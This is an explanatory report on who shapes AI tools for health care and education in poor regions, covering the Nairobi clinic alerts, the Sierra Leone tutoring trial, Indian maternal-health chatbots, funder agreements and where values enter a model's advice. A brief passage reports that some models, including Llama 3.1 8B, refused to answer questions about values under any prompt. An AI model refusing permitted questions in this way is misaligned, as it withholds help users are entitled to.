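# Whose preferences guide AI tools in low-resource health care and education

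## What are these tools, and whose preferences could they follow?

AI tools for low-resource health care and education are programs that advise clinicians, teachers, patients or pupils in places where clinics or schools lack staff, money, equipment or connectivity. Most of the newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. A foundation may pay for such a tool, a company on another continent may supply the model, a ministry may approve its use, a charity or clinic chain may run it, and a nurse or a child may use it. These people and organizations want different things from the tool, and "what they want" can mean several things.

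Vyonne Njeri is a clinical officer in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, deliver much of Kenya's primary care, and Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), she recalls a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, who she thought had a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on her computer with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The box came from AI Consult, a program that sends clinicians' notes to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and displays a warning if the reply points to a problem. Njeri finds about half of its recommendations helpful and says the others are seldom wrong.

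The second scene is a maths lesson in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone, in one of the schools covered by Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Two pupils share a tablet. The "driver" types, the "navigator" takes notes and helps to think, and they swap roles at the next lesson. Their teacher has set the objective, written their opening prompt and put some half-finished questions on the chalkboard. The tablet runs Guided Learning, a feature of the Gemini chatbot that mostly replies with questions and seldom gives a solution. The teacher walks from pair to pair and then leads a class discussion.

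In Nairobi, a health professional uses the model, and the patient never sees the screen (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). In Port Loko, learners type to the model themselves, following a path their teacher has laid out.

### From a general model to a local tool

An LLM is first trained to predict text. The developer's software compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make later guesses more accurate. Developers then commonly have people compare the model's answers, and train it further towards the ones those people prefer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a study of what such systems should do, describes this heavy reliance on human preferences as the usual practice. The model therefore reflects some people's preferences before anyone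 in Nairobi or Port Loko uses it.

The resulting model can discuss fevers or fractions, but it has no information about which blood tests a given clinic can run. Agweyu and colleagues add that most training text on medicine comes from rich countries' health systems, so a model may be poorly suited to the diseases, record-keeping and shortages in poorer countries. The implementer, the organisation that builds the local tool on a model and runs it, is largely responsible for closing that gap.

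The implementer of AI Consult is Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of Penda and OpenAI, describes how Penda relied on a system prompt. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the implementer gives the model and the user usually does not see. Penda's contains facts about Penda, a summary of clinical guidelines, and sample replies in green, yellow and red. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in certain fields, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the record system sends the model the prompt and the notes so far. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, but the clinician still makes the decision. Green shows a tick on the screen, yellow shows a bell that she may ignore, and red shows a pop-up that she must acknowledge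 before she goes on.

Penda's staff wrote those sample replies so that missing vital signs produce a red alert. They were more lenient about gaps in a patient's history, because acting on every such alert would have changed clinicians' record-keeping more than Penda thought practical. Since all of this is outside the model, Penda can replace GPT-4o and keep the rest.

Two other methods are common. In retrieval, the software finds passages in chosen documents and gives them to the model to base its answer on. The Myna Mahila Foundation, a Mumbai charity, uses retrieval in Myna Bolo, its WhatsApp chatbot on sexual and reproductive health, which can also pass a question to a human expert. In fine-tuning, an existing model is trained further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. This takes more skill and money than writing a prompt, so the developer often does it. Google tuned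 Guided Learning to put understanding ahead of direct answers, as Ghahramani writes in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026).

Some tools serve community health workers rather than patients or clinicians with diplomas. These workers are local people with short training who give basic care and advice. One Indian programme has over a million of them, all women, known as ASHAs. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2025) studies a WhatsApp chatbot for these women that is also backed by experts.

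### Who might have a say

Seven kinds of party have some claim on what a tool does. For the two opening scenes they are as follows.

| Party | Nairobi clinics | Port Loko schools |
|---|---|---|
| Funder of the trial | Gates Foundation | Gates Foundation and Google.org |
| Model developer | OpenAI | Google |
| Government | Ministry of Health and county authorities | Ministry of Basic and Senior Secondary Education |
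| Implementer | Penda Health | EducAid, a charity that runs free schools |
| Frontline worker | Clinical officers | Maths teachers |
| Person served | Patients | Pupils aged 13 or older |
| Family | Guardians of child patients | Parents |

They often want the same thing. Njeri, the baby's parents, Penda and OpenAI presumably all wanted someone to find the heart defect. But the parties in almost any two rows of the table sometimes disagree, in these projects and in similar ones.

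The developer and the implementer of a tool may prefer different answers. OpenAI publishes HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) put 330 HealthBench questions to Myna Bolo, a charity's chatbot. One question asked how much it costs to have a contraceptive coil fitted. Myna Bolo answered that government hospitals fit it free and that a pharmacy sells the device for about 150 to 300 rupees. It lost marks because the criterion called for American insurance cover and a price in dollars. For a woman in Mumbai, Myna Bolo's answer is clearly better. Other cases are less clear. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was depressed, crying every day and sleeping badly, and asked for medicines or home remedies. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing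 a doctor, while HealthBench's criteria called for the names of antidepressants. Dey and colleagues, some of whom work for the charity, count this as bias in the benchmark too. A reader could agree that a chatbot should not recommend prescription drugs and still find the answer thin.

Penda's managers and clinicians disagreed about alerts. In the first month of the rollout, clinicians with AI Consult left red alerts unresolved only slightly less often than colleagues for whom the software ran without displaying anything. The managers reviewed the alerts, judged most of them good, and began sending each clinician their own "left in red" rate and their rank among peers. But the clinicians also had reason to object, because some alerts called for tests that Penda did not offer and the software was often slow. Korom and colleagues report that Penda fixed both problems.

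In Sierra Leone, the trial's designers wanted two pupils to share each device, while four teachers told Google that each child should have one. Another teacher wanted videos to appear only when the instructor asked for them. Pupils in the comparison classes, who had no access, pressed their teachers to include them. Because of the minimum age of 13, the designers left out classrooms with many younger pupils if the school had nowhere else to put those pupils.

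In family planning in India, the government's wishes can conflict with the patient's. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues note in *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) that ASHAs, who are community health workers, are paid for each sterilisation case they counsel and follow up. An ASHA therefore earns more if a woman who would rather wait agrees to be sterilised. Because of India's history of coercive population control, Sehgal and colleagues want AI training tools for ASHAs to assess how a conversation went, not whether the woman agreed.

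A tool could also follow the preferences of the user's family. ARMMAN, an Indian maternal health charity, wants its chatbot to fill the gap between doctors' advice and "incorrect advice from family members or social media". *Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* (2025), a study of maternal health chatbots, instead recommends designs that support decisions a woman makes together with her relatives. Frontline workers' advice can also conflict with a family's preferences when no AI is involved. In focus groups for *'Socheton'* (2025), a study of a reproductive health tool, participants were disappointed that a health worker had suggested menstrual cups in place of homemade cloth napkins. They thought cups were a good product if the family accepted them.

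### Four meanings of "preference"

Suppose that the parties agreed to put the patient first. They would still have to settle which of her preferences counts. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, a philosophical paper on what AI systems should be aligned with, separates several candidates that everyday speech runs together. Four of them, slightly simplified, matter most here:

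- A stated preference is what a person says she wants.
- A revealed preference is what her choices show, which for software often means what she clicks on or ignores.
- An informed preference is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly.
- Her interests are what is good for her, whether or not she would ever ask for it.

One question can show how all of these differ. Sehgal and colleagues had an actor telephone ten ASHAs in Rajasthan as the mother of a nine-month-old girl. The mother wants contraception, but her family resists, and she is wary of Antara, an injection the government introduced in 2017 that protects for three months per dose. This woman could instead ask a chatbot whether she should have the injection.

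She has told the chatbot that she wants to put off another pregnancy and that Antara, a contraceptive injection, worries her. An answer that follows her stated preference leaves out the injection and compares condoms, pills and the coil.

In an invented extension of her case, she has twice collected pills and stopped taking them, and she ignores every message about family planning. A chatbot guided by her choices would drop the subject, but those choices may reflect what her husband and mother-in-law permit. She may even have stopped wanting what she cannot have. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by adjusting to deprivation or unjust limits. *Position* (2024), a review of research on alignment between people and AI, lists this among the standard objections to following revealed preferences, along with the simpler objection that people sometimes prefer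 things that harm them.

To serve her informed preference, the chatbot would ask what she has heard about Antara. It would explain that many women worry about irregular periods, describe the risks of another pregnancy so soon, compare the alternatives and leave the choice with her. She might then accept or refuse the injection, and Sehgal and colleagues treat an informed refusal as a legitimate outcome. Few of the ASHAs came close to this on the telephone. All ten named at least one method, but they listed methods more often than they explained them, and one answered the worry about irregular periods with "No, no, there is no problem." These were short, unannounced calls from a stranger, so they are weak evidence of how an ASHA talks to a neighbour over many visits, but they do show how easily naming the options can be mistaken for informing someone.

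Her interests are the hardest of the four to turn into an answer. If they mean only her physical health, the chatbot should urge her to start a reliable method soon, perhaps Antara. If they include peace at home, it might suggest a method that nobody else will notice, or advise her to wait until she has talked to her husband. Someone has to choose between these readings for her, probably whoever writes the system prompt. So the other parties in the table still influence the answer even when the tool claims to serve her alone.

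*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes the whole approach of aligning AI with preferences. It argues that AI should treat preferences as evidence of a person's values and reasons rather than as the goal. On that view, the chatbot should find out why the woman dislikes the injection. She might fear side effects or have heard something from her sister, and the useful reply depends on which.

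### How to read a trial

Arguments about whether a tool was helpful rely heavily on randomised trials, which assign people or groups by chance to receive the tool or not. Later differences between them can then be attributed to the tool rather than to, say, keener pupils choosing to use it.

In an invented example, a charity randomly picks 100 of 200 pupils to get an AI tutor, and the other 100 carry on as before. At the end, all 200 sit the same test. Pupils with the tutor average 53 points and pupils without it average 50.

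Whether three points is a large gain depends on how widely pupils' scores vary, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD is 10 points in both groups, the gain is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift a pupil from the middle of the untutored group to about its 62nd percentile, ahead of 62 in every 100 pupils. Researchers use SDs to compare trials that set different tests, because the unit does not depend on a test's own scale. However, a gain of 0.3 SD on an easy test of last week's topic is still a smaller achievement than 0.3 SD on a broad examination.

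Researchers often report an odds ratio for yes-or-no outcomes. If 60 of 100 tutored pupils pass and 50 of 100 untutored pupils do, the odds of passing, which are passes divided by failures, are 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 with the tutor and 50 ÷ 50 = 1 without it. The odds ratio is therefore 1.5 ÷ 1 = 1.5. A value of 1 would mean no difference. The tutored group had only 20% more passes, though readers can easily misread 1.5 as 50% more. When the outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two groups' rates. If the outcome is bad, such as a failed treatment, a ratio below 1 favours the tool.

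The charity could have ended up with a slightly better group of pupils by chance, so a good report includes a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. For the test scores, the interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.58 SD. It excludes zero, so researchers would call the gain statistically significant, but it ranges from almost no effect to a very large one. For the odds ratio for passing, the interval runs from about 0.86 to 2.6. It includes 1, so the pass results alone neither rule out nor prove that the tutor made no difference.

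Trials in schools and clinics usually randomly assign whole classrooms or clinicians, rather than individual pupils or patients. Pupils who share a teacher tend to do well or badly together, so the interval around a result is wider for a thousand pupils in a few dozen classrooms than for a thousand pupils assigned individually. Google reports a gain of 0.258 SD for the Sierra Leone classes, with an interval from 0.027 to 0.488. For the Nairobi tool, Agweyu and colleagues report an odds ratio for treatment failure of 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08, after allowing for differences between clinics and between clinicians. That interval includes both a large reduction in the odds of failure and a small increase.

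## Who sets the goals, and who can change or stop a tool?

The Gates Foundation, a Seattle charity chaired by Bill Gates, funded the trials in both Nairobi and Port Loko. In September 2026 it promised at least $1 billion for AI over two years. According to *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (Pollard, 2026), the money is for purposes including local languages, health, teaching and small farms, and the foundation puts less weight on paying for safeguards than on spreading the benefits. Three agreements from earlier that year show in more detail what funders and developers decide before they ask anyone in a clinic or a school.

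In January, OpenAI and the foundation committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to Horizon1000, which aims to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026). In February, the foundation joined two other health charities, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, in the $60 million Evidence for AI in Health initiative (EVAH), which funds evaluations of existing tools. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research centre known for randomised trials, and the African Population and Health Research Center run EVAH. In May, the foundation and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed $200 million over four years in grants, free use of Claude and technical support.

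| | Horizon1000 | Anthropic and Gates Foundation | EVAH, first call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Too few health workers, uneven care | Neglected diseases, schooling, farming, jobs | Frontline workers' clinical decisions |
| Place | Rwanda, then Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria | United States, sub-Saharan Africa, India and others | Applicants choose within three regions |
| Model | OpenAI's | Claude | Applicants choose |
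| Measure of success | Clinics reached; better care | Benchmarks still to come | Six topics from the funders; applicants choose the outcomes |
| Ministries | Partners in deciding how to use the tools | Partners in using health data | May lead a bid, but a bid can go ahead without them |

### Problem, place, model and measure

The case for Horizon1000 starts with a staff shortage. Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends four. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million ‘Horizon 1000’ initiative* that Gates estimates closing the gap would take 180 years at the present pace of hiring and training. The shortage is a strong reason to give clinics more help, but a weaker reason to choose an LLM to provide it.

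Peter Sands, who runs the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, raised the same doubt at Davos the day after the announcement. In Cullinan (2026), *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, Sands points out that many African clinics lack an internet connection and some lack electricity, and warns against "a whole bunch of tools needing a problem to fix". Sands does not oppose AI, and the Global Fund has put $170 million into AI screening for tuberculosis over four years.

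A health minister who agreed with Sands and wanted to connect the clinics first could not spend all of the $50 million on that, because part of it is OpenAI's technology and staff time, which a government can't exchange for solar panels. OpenAI gives a single total for cash and in-kind support, so it is unclear how much a government could redirect even if the partners agreed.

Anthropic and the foundation were more specific about problems. Their research on neglected diseases begins with polio, pre-eclampsia (a dangerous disorder of pregnancy) and HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer. HPV kills about 350,000 people a year, 90% of them in low- and middle-income countries, so the list reflects needs outside rich countries. The partners are also making literacy and numeracy apps for schools in sub-Saharan Africa and India through the Global AI for Learning Alliance (GAILA), a coalition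 they are building with others, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million*.

Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the foundation brings grants, programme design and expertise, while Anthropic brings credits and technical staff. Programme design includes deciding whether a country needs a numeracy app or, say, more textbooks. In Anthropic's account, health ministries become involved on a narrower question, after Claude has already been chosen as the model: how to use health data to place staff, manage supplies and detect outbreaks.

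EVAH's funders leave more to applicants, who choose the country, the tool and the research method. The funders require that the tool help frontline health workers with clinical decisions, and in J-PAL's *Request for Proposals* (2026) they list six topics for study, including workload, fairness between groups, and health outcomes. They had good reason to fund evaluations, because only four of 86 randomised trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023 took place in low- and middle-income countries, according to the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026).

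The list is also much more definite than the measure of success for Horizon1000. OpenAI promises to judge success by "what meaningfully improves care for patients", but the only number it gives for the project is 1,000 clinics, which a programme could reach even if nurses never opened the software.

So far there is more to report about money and plans than about patients. Rwanda was to begin testing in more than 50 clinics, about a twentieth of the target, according to *Gates Foundation and OpenAI Launch $50 Million Horizon1000*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. When Gates toured the country in July, a Kigali newspaper listed Horizon1000 first among the foundation's projects there (allAfrica, *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?*, 2026). EVAH closed its first call for proposals on 1 April, and J-PAL expected to tell applicants in June whether a funder wanted to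 pursue them. The larger EVAH studies run for at least a year, so their results are unlikely to appear before the second half of 2027. Anthropic planned to publish the first of its education resources by the end of 2026.

### Conditions, credits and benchmarks

EVAH's rules are public, so anyone can check which tools they favour. Penda's AI Consult looks like a good fit because it is part of clinicians' routine work, and J-PAL's answers to applicants in its *EVAH Request for Proposals (RFP)* (2026) allow a "wrapper" around an existing LLM. Myna Bolo, the Mumbai chatbot, would not qualify because patients use it themselves. The funders also will not pay to train a model, so a charity whose main problem is that its model handles Kinyarwanda badly could get money for minor local adaptation but not for fine-tuning.

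Conditions like these affect what people build. An organisation that needs trial results to persuade a ministry, and has few other ways to pay for a trial, has a reason to design for clinicians rather than patients. Gates told the Davos audience that people in Africa should have their own free AI "health advisor", but the first EVAH call will produce no evidence about tools of that kind. The funders can fairly answer that a tool must not change while it is being evaluated, and that this is only the first call.

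Other conditions give the regions concerned more control. The lead applicant must be legally registered and have real operations in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia, the head of the project must work there, and at least 80% of the money must go to organisations there. EVAH's largest grants are $3 million, so at most $600,000 can go to organisations elsewhere, including a foreign company's licence fees. This is a serious restriction, but the registered country office of a foreign organisation can also lead a bid. The three funders make the final decision on each grant, and applicants must be able to accept the terms of all three before they apply.

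These rules give ministries and patients a weaker position. A ministry may lead a bid or supply the clinics, but J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health Initiative Application Guidelines* make a letter of support from the ministry optional. The only letter a bid may need is from the organisation whose clinics will use the tool, which could be a private chain. The funders encourage applicants to involve the community but do not require it as a separate activity.

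Credits also steer projects, because a credit is prepaid use of one developer's model and recipients tend to build on that model. Their staff then write prompts that suit it, check its answers against local guidelines, and may win a ministry's approval based on those checks.

In an invented example, a clinic chain sends a model 500,000 queries a year at one cent each, and credits cover the whole $5,000. When the credits run out, a rival developer offers an equally good model for half the price. Switching would save $2,500 a year, but the chain would have to repeat its clinical checks at a cost of $40,000. Recovering that cost would take 16 years, so the chain keeps its current supplier. Real figures will differ, but checking medical advice takes clinicians' time, which these places lack. I therefore expect the checking, more than the price, to tie a clinic to its supplier.

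Several things limit that dependence. Penda could keep its system prompt if it replaced GPT-4o. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, told the Davos audience that her government was also talking to Anthropic about a national health intelligence platform. In July 2026 the Gates Foundation granted Fab AI, a Geneva organisation, $3,999,622 over 29 months to fine-tune small open-source models for African classrooms (Gates Foundation, *Fab AI Foundation*, 2026). A school network can keep its own copy of such a model and run it without the developer's permission, if it can find people to maintain it.

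The Gates Foundation is backing rival suppliers, which is good for implementers because a charity that falls out with OpenAI can try Anthropic. Implementers have less choice of funder, and losing the foundation's favour means losing favour with a partner in all three agreements.

Benchmarks are the least visible of these influences. Anthropic and the foundation plan to create them for health care, maths tutoring, college advising and curriculum design. If ministries and charities choose models by their benchmark scores, developers will train them to score well. A benchmark for Malawian classrooms could repeat the kind of mistake in the HealthBench rule that penalised Myna Bolo. Anthropic will also help write tests for its own model. Publishing the tests partly addresses these problems because a ministry can inspect them and add questions. According to The Next Web, open datasets, including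 the planned ones on African languages, could improve competitors' models as well as Claude.

### The partners' own account

The partners say they support decisions that Africans make. OpenAI writes of backing "African leadership and medical experts". According to a news report on LexisNexis, the partnership plans to work out with African leaders "how best to use the technology". A government can decline to take part, but that wording leaves open only how to use AI, not whether to use it.

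For Rwanda, the partners' account is largely right. Ingabire had her own list of uses: decision support for more than 60,000 community health workers, about 70% of whose cases are malaria, and better forecasts of which medicines will run short. She also insists that models be trained on Rwanda's own data. The government opened a National Health Intelligence Centre in April 2025, nine months before Horizon1000, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre* (2026). After President Paul Kagame met Gates in July 2026, his office described their cooperation as a way to "advance Rwanda's development priorities", according to allAfrica's *Kagame, Gates Discuss Cooperation in Health, AI, Agriculture* (2026). Rwanda has some bargaining power because it has its own plan and two possible suppliers.

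Rwanda is not typical, however. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, gives two reasons for starting there: a severe shortage of staff and a government already eager for the technology. Partners who begin with an eager government learn little about what happens when a ministry objects. Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, which Gates named as the next countries, may be better tests of that.

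Aid cuts also weaken a ministry's position. The United States had shut down its aid agency about a year before Horizon1000, and other Western donors had cut spending too. Bishop (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* that the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, concedes that savings from AI cannot replace the billions that governments have cut. A ministry that has just lost money for drugs and nurses will find it hard to refuse an AI project, even if it would rather have the drugs.

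Gates replies to calls for caution that delay also does harm. In allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026), he argues that the gap in health will grow if AI reaches Africa only after richer countries have benefited. This is a good reason to start early, but less clearly a reason to settle the goals before consulting, because partners who start early could also consult early.

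Sands expects poorer countries to adopt AI faster, partly because they regulate it less and partly because few workers there will say "This has taken my job". He may be right about the speed, but workers who refuse to use a bad tool put pressure on its owner to fix it, and regulators can do the same. Ministers are an imperfect substitute for either because a government may want things its citizens do not, as India's payments for sterilisation cases illustrate.

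### Control after launch

Suppose a tool for community health workers is running in 200 public clinics and starts advising them to refer far too many feverish children to hospital. A health worker can ignore the advice. The implementer can rewrite the system prompt, perhaps within a day, or switch the tool off. The ministry can order its clinics to stop using it, and the funder can stop paying. Who acts first probably depends on who notices the problem, and the implementer usually has the best access to the records.

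If the cause is an update to the model, the developer has the most control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers decides when to release a new version and when to retire the old one. The implementer can often choose among the available versions, but it cannot keep one that the developer has withdrawn. The model behind the lessons in Sierra Leone changed during the trial, so even a careful study may not describe one fixed product. A ministry that wants a say over updates would need to secure it in the contract, for instance by requiring notice and new tests. An implementer with its own copy of an open model avoids forced updates, but the old model's mistakes remain until the implementer corrects them.

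Penda is an example of an implementer with real control. It wrote the rules for alerts and could evidently turn the alerts on and off for individual staff members, since only some clinicians saw them during the study.

The grants leave ownership mostly unchanged. EVAH lets companies keep their intellectual property and does not ask them to publish their models or code. In return, they must share findings and must not unreasonably restrict access to the benefits, and applicants who plan to sell a tool should explain how its price will suit poorer countries. Research data may stay in the country where the study takes place, though wider agreements on national health data raise questions of consent that a grant cannot settle. The application form also includes questions about dependence on one vendor and contracts that limit what researchers may publish. The funders evidently know of both dangers,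 but these questions offer less protection than a ban would.

A tool can stop because its funding ends, even if nobody decides to stop it. EVAH pays for licences and model use only during the evaluation, which lasts 3 to 12 months for early studies and 12 to 24 months for larger ones. In the optional letter, a ministry says it is willing to look at the results and consider adopting the tool. If the ministry then has no budget for it, clinicians could lose a tool that the trial had just found useful. Adegoke, whose publication receives foundation money for one of its series, reports that earlier technology projects struggled once their initial funding ran down, and that critics expect the upkeep of AI to strain health systems. Gates calls the $50 million "just the beginning", and the foundation will probably fund many of these projects again. But it plans to close in 2045 (Gates Foundation,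 2026), so ministries or users will eventually have to pay for whatever they want to keep.

How users can complain depends heavily on who they are. EVAH's applicants must obtain ethical approval before they begin research on people, and they should describe how they will find and handle harmful advice. They do not always need an independent oversight committee. These arrangements last only as long as the study, and afterward users have to rely on the implementer, the clinic or a regulator. Penda's clinicians could complain to their employer, which could change the tool, and teachers in the Sierra Leone trial could complain to Google. Complaining is harder for patients, because EVAH leaves it to local ethics guidance and regulation whether clinics must tell them about the AI. A patient who does not know that a model advised the clinician can complain only about the clinician.

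## At which points do values enter a tool's behaviour?

A user who knows she is talking to a chatbot still cannot tell who shaped its answer. In Mumbai, a newly married woman told a chatbot that her family was pressing her to have a baby but she did not want one yet, and asked what to do. The chatbot gave her information on preventing pregnancy but did not address the pressure from her family, which was what she needed help with.

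Deva, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?*, report this exchange in a study of a chatbot that the Myna Mahila Foundation, the charity behind Myna Bolo, tested on a website. The testers were women from an underserved migrant neighbourhood, and Myna paid them to ask questions. They wrote in Hinglish, which is Hindi typed in Roman letters and mixed with English. In the chatbot's final design, a question like the newlywed's goes through four steps:

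1. GPT-4 corrects the spelling and grammar and translates the question into English.
2. The software searches Myna's own medical documents for passages on the topic.
3. GPT-4 writes an answer based on those passages. The prompt tells it to answer as a female Indian gynaecologist with more than 25 years' experience, who is talking to women with little knowledge of biology.
4. The software puts the answer into Hinglish, replaces medical terms with local ones from a dictionary that Myna maintains, and simplifies the sentences.

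The chatbot could have lost the detail about family pressure at several of these steps. A search of medical documents is likely to find passages about pills rather than about pressure from mothers-in-law, and a model playing a gynaecologist will probably answer as a gynaecologist would. Deva and colleagues observed that the chatbot picked up the medical terms in a question but missed the family context, though they did not trace the failure to one step.

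Values also enter before the first step, when the developer trains the model, and after the last, when staff review the answers.

| Point of entry | Who controls it | A judgement made there | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and default rules | Developer | How much weight personal choice gets against family duty | Advice suits an American better than a Nigerian |
| System prompt | Implementer | What role the model plays, and whose decision it is | A false statement about local custom overrides better information |
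| Documents for retrieval | Implementer, and whoever wrote them | Which sources count as authoritative | Guidance is one-sided or contradictory |
| Wording and localisation | Implementer's programmers and health staff | How frank to be | The software answers a different question |
| Rules for silence | Implementer | Whether a wrong answer is worse than none | A user with nowhere else to go gets no help |
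| Review | Doctors, nurses and other staff | Whose opinion settles a doubt | Reviewers are too busy or too worried to reply |

### The developer's training and default rules

An implementer that sends a model a question without further instructions gets the model developer's idea of good advice. Several studies from 2026 measured whose values that advice resembles.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models ten questions from international values surveys, on topics such as God, abortion and national pride. They then placed the ten models that gave enough answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which charts countries by people's answers to such surveys. One axis runs from concern with survival to concern with self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. All ten models fell in the self-expressive half, as earlier GPT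 models had. The ten included all four Chinese models tested, so a ministry would not necessarily avoid this leaning by choosing a Chinese supplier.

The remaining two refused too many questions. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, gave no answer under any prompt on whether abortion or homosexuality can be justified. A model that gives no opinion on abortion may still explain the procedure, but a reproductive health charity would need to check that it does.

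The models' exact positions were much less reliable than their general direction. In 49 of 117 model-question pairs, chance and rewording changed a model's answers more than the models differed from one another. Changing only the prompt's tone moved one model 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a question's framing could shift scores by more than 20% of the scale, although the ranking of its 20 models stayed much the same. The evidence therefore supports a general Western lean, but it is too noisy to match a model to a particular country.

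People mostly ask these tools for advice, which survey questions test only indirectly. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, for users in ten countries. The study used two other AI models to score each reply from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), then compared the scores with survey answers from the user's country. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 0.82 for India and 1.85 for Nigeria. By topic, it was widest for wives' careers and arranged marriage. On work, however, the models urged more deference to a manager than expected from the surveys.

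These gaps are easy to overinterpret because a score for advice and an average survey answer measure different things, even on the same five-point scale. If a model's advice scored 3.7 for everyone, the gap would be about +1.8 for Nigeria, whose survey score is 1.94, and −0.4 for Japan, whose survey score is 4.07. Both gaps are close to the reported figures, so similar advice for everyone could explain them, whereas Jeripity Venkata attributes Japan's to outdated stereotypes in the training data. But India's survey score of 2.08 would then imply a gap of about +1.6, twice the reported one, so the models probably did adapt their advice for Indian users.

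In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested the default more directly by asking three open models what a person should do in 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. When the question named no country, replies matched the documented customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the United States changed the models' internal computation less than naming any other country did, so in effect the models handled a question with no country as a question about the United States.

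*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) connects a Western, secular default with a tendency to leave religion out of answers. It also cites research that examined 19 models and concluded that complete neutrality may be impossible. If so, developers cannot avoid choosing defaults, but they can choose them with care and publish them.

### The system prompt

The implementer can change some of this easily by naming the country in its system prompt. In Arif and colleagues' tests, this cut the lead of the English-speaking countries to between 7 and 9 points. But it does not help everywhere. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study of GPT models in which naming a nationality improved the match for only 71 to 81% of countries. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some prompts improved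 the average fit but made it worse for particular countries. A charity in Mumbai should therefore test its prompt on local questions.

A prompt can also imply whose decision is at stake. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that models favoured the patient's autonomy when the prompt described a medical decision as hers. They favoured her welfare when the decision was a clinician's, and fairness to everyone when it was a committee's. Myna's prompt puts a senior gynaecologist in charge of the conversation, yet Myna also wants women to make their own decisions about their health. The chatbot's answers sometimes reflected this aim. When a tester asked about women's role in family planning, it answered that the responsibility was not theirs alone and that men could use condoms or have a vasectomy. Deva and colleagues credit this to Myna's deliberate support for women's agency.

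Models tend to follow what the prompt states, so errors in it matter a great deal. Arif and colleagues tested three models on cases involving local customs, such as the Indonesian custom that a host does not open a birthday present in front of the guest. When the prompt named only the country, the models' advice fitted the custom in 58 to 75% of cases. Stating the custom correctly raised this to 93 to 96%. Stating the opposite lowered it to 16 to 43%, even though the models could often answer correctly from the country's name alone. Further training on examples of false claims raised that last figure to 85 to 93%, but small charities may struggle to do such training. Myna tried fine-tuning for a different purpose, helping its chatbot understand questions, and gave up because of the cost and poor results.

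### The documents

Retrieval gives the implementer more control over facts, but it also gives influence to whoever wrote the documents. Myna developed its own documents, and a charity that does this has to decide what counts as medical consensus. Deva and colleagues define this as evidence-based medicine and set aside Ayurveda, homeopathy and the other traditional systems that many Indians use and the Indian government supports through a separate ministry. Their definition is easy to defend on medical grounds because the evidence for these systems is limited. But a chatbot that follows it will give a woman who trusts an Ayurvedic practitioner answers from a source she might not have chosen.

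ASHABot, the chatbot for community health workers (ASHAs) in Rajasthan, relies on government material instead. Khushi Baby, an Indian charity, and researchers from Microsoft built it around the government's seven-part training module for ASHAs. When Khushi Baby tested it with 197 questions that ASHAs often ask, it could not answer 76, mostly because the handbooks did not cover the topic. The team added documents to fill the gaps. In a pilot, three of the nine wrong answers came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, for example about doses.

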